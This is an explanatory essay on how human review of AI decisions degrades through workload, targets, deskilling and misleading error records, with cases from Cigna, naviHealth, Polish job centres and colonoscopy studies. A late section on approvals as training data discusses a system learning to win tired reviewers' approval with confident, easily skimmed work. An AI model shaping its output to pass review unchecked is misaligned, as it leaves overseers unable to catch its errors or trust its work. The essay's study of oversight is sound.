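Most trials of AI assistance would not detect these changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the tool.

One common trial design shows the AI's recommendation on a random half of cases and hides it on the rest. This works if each decision is independent of the last. But after a few weeks, the AI has already influenced how a caseworker decides the cases where its recommendation is hidden. When she does see the recommendation, she has had only half the exposure she would get if the office used the AI on every case. The trial's two conditions therefore don't match either an office without the AI or one that uses it on every case.

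Wang and Baiocchi divide the AI's total effect into two parts:

*total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect*

The immediate effect is what happens when somebody uses the AI for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between somebody who has used it all along and somebody who starts today. "Habituation" is broader here than in psychology because it includes every change that comes with exposure. If people learn to use the tool better, the habituation effect is positive.

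Suppose that in June, caseworkers who have never had the AI get 80% of claims right, those who receive it that month get 90% right, and those who have had it since January get 84% right. The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points, the habituation effect is a loss of 6, and the total effect is a gain of 4. A one-day trial would measure only the 10-point gain. Comparing the January group's results in January and June would not isolate the habituation effect either, because the June claims might be harder.

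Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring both parts with a trial in which some people have the AI throughout, others never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. In any month, people who are new to the AI and people who are used to it would both be handling that month's cases. The groups that stop would show how well people decide after the AI is taken away.

Such a trial could settle much of what the code-review study left open. The design assumes that nobody updates the AI during the trial, so improving output could not explain a rise in reviewers' trust or approvals. It also measures whether decisions were right, rather than how many the reviewers approved. If decisions got worse with exposure to the AI, it would still be unclear whether people had begun to follow it too readily or to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out.

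The main drawback is that it needs many people. A year-long trial with monthly steps has 24 groups: one that always has the AI, one that never does, 11 that start using it in different months and 11 that stop in different months. Even one caseworker per group makes 24 people, and a reliable estimate would take many more. A national benefits agency could run such a trial, but our caseworker's office is too small.

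## How workload, targets and the cost of disagreeing push reviewers to approve

Repeated exposure to the AI changed the caseworker's job, but so did her managers. They raised her daily load from 42 drafts to 210, which cut her time per draft from ten minutes to two. They also decide what to measure her on and what she must do to reject a draft. Decisions like these can push a reviewer towards approval even if she never gets tired and trusts the AI exactly as much as it deserves.

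### Time per case

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a system called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) to check bills for about 50 cheap tests and treatments. The company keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each one. If the diagnosis on the bill is on the list, the software approves payment. If it isn't, one of Cigna's doctors has to sign the denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

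In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal Cigna documents that the company's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that speed and more than 4,000 hours at two minutes a claim. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

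One of the refused bills was for a $350 vitamin D test. A doctor had ordered it because the patient had persistent bone pain, and it had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, saying the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and overturned the decision. A doctor who saw only the codes couldn't have known why the test made sense.

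The savings depended on the reviews being this short. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Officials expected about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. At $200 per ordinary review, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, and adding the test would have lost money.

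Cigna disputes most of this account. It says that PxDx is simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or AI, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. These figures don't address the complaint about review time, because the doctors sign only the denials. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. A few seconds might be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, which is what Cigna asked of its doctors, but not to find out whether the patient needed the test.

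Former Cigna doctors have also described pressure to work fast on other kinds of review. ProPublica later reported, in a story reposted by the physicians' campaign group PNHP, that Cigna shared a monthly table of case counts with more than 70 doctors. Three former medical directors took the table to mean that the company valued speed. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that one of them said speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna replied that it does not allow rubber-stamping and did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

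Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let other claims continue, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to the people it insured. The judge rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He was ruling on what the patients alleged, and no court has yet decided how long the reviews took. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026), and the trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

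### Targets tied to the prediction

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve the machine's decisions if her employer measures her by how closely her own match them. Former employees describe this kind of pressure at naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's notes in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

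Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with similar people in a database of six million and predicts how long they will need to stay. A case manager gathers the patient's records and either argues for more days or recommends that payment stop. One of the company's doctors makes the final decision.

In a 2023 series for the health news site STAT, Casey Ross and Bob Herman found from internal documents that naviHealth judged case managers partly on how closely they kept to these predictions. In 2022, the combined length of stay of a case manager's patients had to be within 3% of the algorithm's projection. In 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%.

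One case manager who spoke to Ross and Herman had 27 patients at the time. If the algorithm gave each of them 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% margin would allow about four and a half extra days for the whole group, which one patient who caught pneumonia could use up.

Chance could also use up the margin. Suppose the predictions are right on average, and the time patients need varies around them with a standard deviation of five days. Even if every patient leaves on the right day, the group will overrun the margin about 43% of the time. Discharging patients on the predicted date is a more reliable way to meet the target.

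According to one training document, case managers were also supposed to answer a nurse who argued that a patient was not safe to leave by saying that the projection was based on similar patients and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" An individual review is supposed to answer that question. When one 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery could not yet climb the stairs in his home, a manager told his case manager to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. The company later fired this case manager for late paperwork and for missing her goals, including her length-of-stay goal.

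UnitedHealth says naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor encourages staff to do so. It says its medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson called the 1% target one of several measures and said the company did not apply it to individual patients. That may be the formal policy, but a case manager can only change the group's total by changing when individual patients leave.

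The target does not prove that patients left too early, because nursing homes earned more by keeping people longer and some stays were probably unnecessary. Ross and Herman cite federal records showing that insurers or independent reviewers eventually reversed most appealed denials of skilled nursing care. But people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be much lower.

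Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The remaining claims depend on whether the company broke a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations on care after a hospital stay. The order also cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the nH Predict algorithm. The algorithm, the targets or another policy change could have caused that rise, and the personnel records may help show which did.

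No court has ruled on whether the algorithm replaced the doctors' judgment. Elkins (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

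### The cost of disagreeing

From 2014, job centres in Poland sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and a computer calculated a score and assigned the profile. The profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated furthest from finding work, qualified for the least.

Clerks could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation. If at least 5% of the profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most 12% of the errors.

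Clerks could accept the computer's profile without doing anything further, but to change it they had to give a reason and take responsibility for the result. Researchers who studied the system attributed the low figure to clerks' lack of time, their fear of trouble with supervisors, and their belief that the computer was objective. Only the last of these involves trust in the machine. A clerk who was sure the profile was wrong could still decide that changing it was not worth the trouble. Reviewers also have to make the effort of checking before they know whether they disagree.

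She also risks more by overriding the computer than by going along with it, because a wrong override is her mistake alone. When she accepts a wrong profile, she has followed the procedure, and probably nobody will notice the error.

The override rate may make the clerks look more passive than they were. A clerk who disliked the likely result could record an answer differently during the interview and get the profile she wanted without an override being counted. Some of the profiles that clerks left unchanged were also correct. The rate is therefore an upper limit on how often clerks openly corrected the computer, and it doesn't measure how often they wanted to.

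The labour ministry presented the profiling as an aid to the clerk, who kept the final say. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because the rules on what data job centres could collect should have been in an act of parliament rather than a ministerial regulation. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks had real control. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

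### Tempo

A target in war may move within the hour, whereas a benefits claim can usually wait until the next day. A slow check can therefore mean losing the target, and commanders may want new targets faster than anyone can examine them.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that the system had rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a marked person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One described his own role as a stamp of approval, and another recalled constant pressure to produce more targets.

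According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred marked people and considered about 90% of them correct. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked as militants. Confirming a target's sex would stop a strike on a woman marked by mistake, but even a careful officer using that check would miss a civilian man who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 would take about 200 hours, while spending half an hour on each would take 18,500.

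The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify or predict who is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on what the system does, but less on how the officers behaved, because officers can skip an examination that the army requires. The testimony of six anonymous people can't establish how common the practice was, and the logs that could are presumably secret. Neither account includes a count of the wrong targets that the checks stopped.

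Evidence from the US Army also mostly concerns speed. A 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described a unit that used the Maven Smart System, software that brings together intelligence and helps staff select targets. In exercises, about 20 people reportedly matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The software took over much of the routine work, so the 20 were not necessarily careless, but the comparison doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

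### When output grows faster than reviewing hours

Nobody has to order reviewers to hurry for their time per case to shrink. It is enough for the AI's output to grow while the number of reviewers stays the same:

*minutes per case = total reviewing minutes ÷ number of cases*

Suppose the benefits office has five caseworkers who each review drafts for seven hours a day, a total of 2,100 minutes. At first they receive 210 drafts a day, so they have ten minutes for each, and a full reading takes eight. Then the number of drafts grows by 30% a year, because AI tools help people file more claims and the office uses its own system for more kinds of decision.

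| Year | Drafts per day | Minutes per draft | Share the office could read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 210 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 273 | 7.7 | 96% |
| 2 | 355 | 5.9 | 74% |
| 3 | 461 | 4.6 | 57% |
| 4 | 600 | 3.5 | 44% |
| 6 | 1,014 | 2.1 | 26% |

In the third year, the office could read 57% of the drafts properly and send out the rest with a note that nobody had reviewed them. Or it could divide the time equally, so that every draft got under five minutes and a caseworker's signature. Managers have an obvious reason to prefer equal division, because it lets the office keep reporting that a person reviews every decision.

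With five more caseworkers, the office could read everything in full for about three and a half years instead of ten months. That gain of just over two and a half years would be the same however much spare time the office had at the start. *Flow-by-Flow* proves more generally that if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage and the reviewing hours grow only by a fixed amount each year, the workload eventually exceeds them. Slowing the workload's growth gains more time than a single round of hiring.

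The calculation assumes that a full reading always takes eight minutes, but better tools could shorten the reading, for example by putting the payslip next to the figure it supports. The problem is also less serious where the organisation controls the number of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a hospital with a fixed staff and a steady number of patients may be able to keep up, while a patent office must accept every application it receives. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

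Patent offices also provide some evidence that experts approve more when they have less time. Examiners who are promoted get fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which examiners searched less for earlier inventions after a promotion and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. Greater experience should help examiners find earlier inventions faster, so the lower validity suggests that the lost hours mattered. These examiners were reviewing human work, but reviewers of AI judgments face the same time pressure.

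Systems of AI agents working together could make the shortage worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

### What managers see

Suppose that 4% of the office's drafts are wrong and a caseworker who reads a draft in full catches 70% of the errors. At the start, about 8.4 of the 210 daily drafts are wrong, and the caseworkers catch 5.9 of them and miss 2.5. By the third year, about 18.5 of the 461 daily drafts are wrong. If the caseworkers read as many drafts in full as they can and let the rest through, they catch 7.4 errors and miss 11.1.

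The number of escaped errors has more than quadrupled, but the office looks better in the manager's statistics. It makes over twice as many decisions with the same staff, and the caseworkers correct more errors than before. The manager can count those corrections, but an escaped error looks like any other finished case until the claimant complains.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If a fifth of the 17,800 expected denials for the nerve test were wrong, and 5% of the patients affected won an appeal, Cigna would see 178 reversals a year, or 1% of the denials. A manager could easily read that as a sign that the system was almost always right, even though 20% of the denials would be wrong.

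Managers also see the gains from faster review sooner and more directly than the harm from wrong decisions. The benefits office saves staff time this month, and the saving appears in the manager's own budget. A wrong refusal may lead, a year later, to an appeal that another department handles or to unpaid rent that the office never hears about. A manager who gives her caseworkers their ten minutes back will see the backlog grow within a week, and she may never be able to identify a claimant who benefited.

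naviHealth's performance reports had a similar gap. The presentation that Ross and Herman describe recorded the number of patients each case manager handled, how many she spoke to in person, and how close she came to the 1% target. A patient who went home too soon and one who went home at the right time would look the same on these measures. If she then ended up back in hospital, her short stay would even help the case manager to meet the target, since the company counted such stays in the total.

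Managers can create these pressures in good faith. Some may have good reason to think the AI is accurate enough to need little checking, but the figures they usually have would look much the same if it weren't.

### Who takes the blame

When a missed error comes to light, the organisation looks for the person who approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a moral crumple zone. The front of a car is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator who had little power to prevent an automated system's failure can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

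A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits this description. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board gave her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to deal with complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

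The operator was partly to blame, since she could have looked at the road. Elish's idea can still apply, as long as she carries much more of the responsibility than her share of the control. Uber decided how the car would brake, how many people sat in it and how long one person had to watch a road where almost nothing happened.

A reviewer who approves a decision also takes responsibility for it, though less visibly. The doctors who signed Cigna's denials put their names on letters to patients they knew almost nothing about. At naviHealth, case managers told angry families that a doctor would make the final decision, but the doctor relied on records that the case managers had compiled while working to a target. UnitedHealth defends itself by saying that medical directors make the adverse decisions, which implies that those directors are responsible if a decision is wrong.

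Blame probably makes reviewers more careful when they have the time and authority to act on it. A caseworker with two minutes per draft can't protect herself by reading everything, and overriding drafts she hasn't read would only create new errors. She can still meet her target by approving drafts, and hope she isn't blamed for the wrong ones.

If the cleaner appeals, the file will contain the draft refusal, the caseworker's name and the time she approved it, but it probably won't mention the daily target, the two colleagues the office never replaced, or the 209 other drafts she had to deal with that day.

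## Why lost oversight is hard to recover: fading skill and misleading records

If the managers of the benefits office wanted careful review back, they could cut each caseworker's load from 210 drafts a day to 42, which would give her ten minutes again for each. But after two years of approving drafts, she may no longer be able to work out an entitlement on her own. The managers would also have to justify the extra salaries when their own statistics show almost no AI errors.

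### Polish endoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

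Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors regularly worked with and without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

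The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

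The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the detection rate could have fallen because doctors were busier or more tired. These figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown less than it seems. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would show whether they were rushing.

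The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. The analysis adjusted for both changes, but it used only two age groups, split at 60. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

On days with AI, doctors in the same study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% on days without it in the same months and 28.4% before the AI arrived (though the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But changes in the patients or working conditions may also have lowered detection both with and without AI, in which case the AI did not cause the whole fall from 28.4%.

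### Lost skill or changed habits

Two later studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% of patients before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, their rates before and after the AI were about the same, so they had not lost skill or learned anything lasting from it.

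The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), covered three years at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors often improve over three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese centre also kept using AI. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a real loss, since the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

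This is thin evidence for a claim that people often repeat as settled. *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. In a reply to letters about that study, Budzyń and two colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose one in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. A doctor used to the AI's markers might wait for them instead of searching the whole image. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a "skill reallocation", in which people practise the tasks that the AI does reliably less and attend more to other parts of the job, in one of the letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence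 in colonoscopy*. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

A manager who wants to restore oversight needs to know whether a doctor missed an adenoma out of habit or because of lost skill, even though the harm to the patient is the same. A doctor might drop a habit within days of being told about it, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. All these studies measured how well doctors find growths without AI, but none measured how often they notice what the AI has missed, which is what a reviewer has to do.

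### Never learning the task

Our caseworker decided claims from scratch for years before the office switched on the drafting function. A colleague who joined afterwards has only ever worked from drafts. If the system fails, the caseworker can return to her old method, though she may be slow and make mistakes. Her colleague would first have to learn how to decide a claim without a draft, and the people who could teach this may have left. Bainbridge's contemporaries had the same worry about later generations of operators in automated plants.

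The evidence on learning is better, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 software engineers who regularly programmed in Python but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

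The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz that tested whether they understood the concepts, could read code and could find errors in it, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into groups by how they had worked. Anthropic, where both did this research, reports the size and results of each of these groups.

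| How the engineers used the AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
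| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, so they learned roughly as much as those who had no AI. All 12 used the AI to understand the code, whether or not they had written it themselves. The people in the first row worked almost exactly like those who had the AI write everything, except that they asked follow-up questions afterwards. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. The scores are also very uncertain because each group had only two to seven people. The randomised part of the study supports the 17-point gap, but not the claim that asking for explanations would have closed it.

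The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure how long the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students twice, and those who had worked without AI scored higher both times. Immediately after the session, 24% of the AI users could not recall any line of the code they had submitted. This rose to 41% by the second test, but stayed at 4% among the other students. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain some of their advantage.

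Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who benefited had mainly used it to get concepts explained. Those who had it write text for them did not keep their improvement once they could no longer use it. The review also covers a group of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. These patterns agree with Shen and Tamkin's, though again the participants chose how to use the AI.

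Colonoscopy provides some counter-evidence. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result. But an AI that marks a polyp while the trainee is looking at the same image might also teach her what polyps look like. A finished draft gives a new caseworker much less of this practice, because she sees an answer without having to look for one.

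The office can't tell from AI-assisted work who has learned the task. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's performance with AI overstated how well they later did without it. When working unaided, those who had earlier asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Some of that difference may have existed beforehand, because people chose whether to ask for help.

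*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes a similar point about 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Two people can produce the same work with AI even if one has used it to practise and the other to avoid practising. Yao's results are consistent with supervised contests without AI revealing the difference. The benefits office has no such test. Its new caseworker approves 210 drafts a day, as many as her experienced colleague, so a manager could reasonably conclude that she is fully trained.

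### How unread errors make the AI look accurate

Many organisations would naturally judge their AI by how often reviewers correct it. But a correction requires both an error by the AI and a reviewer who notices it. If reviewers make no mistaken overrides, then:

*recorded error rate = true error rate × catch rate*

In the second office from the earlier arithmetic, the AI gets 4% of decisions wrong and reviewers catch 15% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, they catch and record six errors, and the other 34 take effect as ordinary finished cases. The recorded error rate is 0.6%, so the AI looks 99.4% accurate to the manager when it is 96% accurate.

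This affects the decision whether to keep reviewing. With the costs we assumed earlier, checking pays if more than 2.9% of drafts are wrong, so it pays at the true rate of 4%. But a manager who uses the recorded rate of 0.6% will calculate that a 10-euro check saves only 2.10 euros on average and conclude that the office is wasting money. She may then cut reviewing time further, which lowers the catch rate and makes next year's record look even better.

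The record can improve while the AI gets worse. The first two columns of the table show the offices from the earlier arithmetic. The third shows the second office after an update has doubled the AI's error rate and reviewers have become less attentive.

| | Careful review | Little review | Little review after a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 15% | 5% |
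| Recorded error rate | 7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 cases | 30 | 34 | 76 |

From the first column to the second, the AI becomes two and a half times as accurate, but going by the record, it would appear nearly twelve times as accurate. From the second column to the third, escaped errors more than double while the recorded rate falls by a third.

Mistaken overrides and successful appeals also affect real records. A mistaken override counts as an AI error, so ten of them would raise the recorded error rate in the second column from 0.6% to 1.6%. Successful appeals add some of the errors that reviewers missed, but if one in 20 of those 34 claimants won an appeal, the record would gain fewer than two errors.

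A record of corrections understates the AI's errors whenever reviewers miss more errors than they wrongly "correct". No published field study seems to measure how many organisations rely on such a record, or how often they have cut review because of one. An organisation that audits its AI separately would avoid the problem.

Asking reviewers what they missed is unlikely to help. In a review of complacency in medicine, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) describe interviews with the clinicians from a 2023 experiment, probably the one on knee scans. The clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, although the researchers linked many of their errors to automation bias.

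Companies that collect a lot of data on their AI can have the same gap. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity and on how often staff intervene in an agent's work, but none on whether staff understand that work. Staff might intervene because they read the code and found a fault, or only because the program crashed. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A few such statements don't establish how common this is, and the published figures don't measure it.

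The benefits office could estimate its true error rate by having people decide a random sample of claims without seeing the drafts. In 200 claims, they should find about eight errors if the AI is wrong 4% of the time, but only one or two if the 0.6% figure is right.

The office needs auditors who can still decide a claim unaided. If they have lost the skill, or never had it, and notice only half of the errors, they will find about four errors in 200 claims and report an error rate of 2%. That is below the 2.9% at which checking is worthwhile, so it would seem safe to review less. Caseworkers would then get even less practice. To be able to return to careful review, the office therefore has to keep some people practising without AI, a remedy that a later section considers.

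### When approvals become training data

So far, the AI has not learned from the caseworker's approvals. But developers often train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approvals could make a system harder to oversee.

In the simplest case, the system could learn to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose the AI drafts 20 wrong refusals because it treats arrears as ordinary income, and the caseworkers catch 15% of them. If the developer counts every approval as a correct answer, this treatment of arrears will be marked correct in 17 training examples and wrong in three. Training on these examples would tend to reinforce the error.

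Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned about how the system presents its work. A tired reviewer might approve a plan because the explanation reads well, when an alert one might have examined it and withheld approval. If the developer treats both decisions as equally good evidence, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review harder, so later approvals become an even worse guide to quality. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever a developer trains a system to win approval and approval no longer means that someone has checked the work.

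This argument comes from a position paper, which reports no experiment showing the whole cycle in a working system. Parts of it have support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred more flattering models to less flattering ones, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But nobody has shown that training an agent on such approvals makes its plans easier to skim or its errors harder to catch.

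The cycle also depends on how the developer uses the approvals. It can't start if the office's system never learns from them, and a developer could give more weight to decisions that an independent check has confirmed. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training on people's preferences can be part of oversight if somebody audits the approvals this way. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they think weakens people's ability to correct a model. But AI feedback should also reduce the influence of tired reviewers, so its overall effect on this problem is unclear.

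If the cycle occurred at the benefits office, the managers would see caseworkers approving more drafts and spending less time on each one, just as they would if the AI had improved.

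## What the law counts as real human involvement

Whether a caseworker decided a claim or only signed off on it can determine the claimant's legal rights. If the cleaner challenges the refusal of her claim, a court or regulator may have to work out what the caseworker did before signing. Several laws and official guidelines now try to distinguish review from rubber-stamping, and most of them don't count a signature alone as review.

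### When a signed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit, or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

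The EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in guidelines they adopted in 2017. That reading would let the benefits office avoid Article 22 by having a person click once per claim. Britain's regulator at the time, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised the position in 2019 by saying that reviewers must not "routinely" apply the machine's recommendation. They have to weigh it up and interpret it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

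Our caseworker can meet this standard when she has ten minutes per draft. With two minutes, she still has the authority but weighs up very little, so most of her decisions would probably count as solely automated even though she signed them.

Rubber-stamping is hard to prove from outside, because a high approval rate can also mean that the AI is good. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO advised organisations to watch for reviewers who both routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO also said reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI.

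In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The ride-hailing company argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge those staff had.

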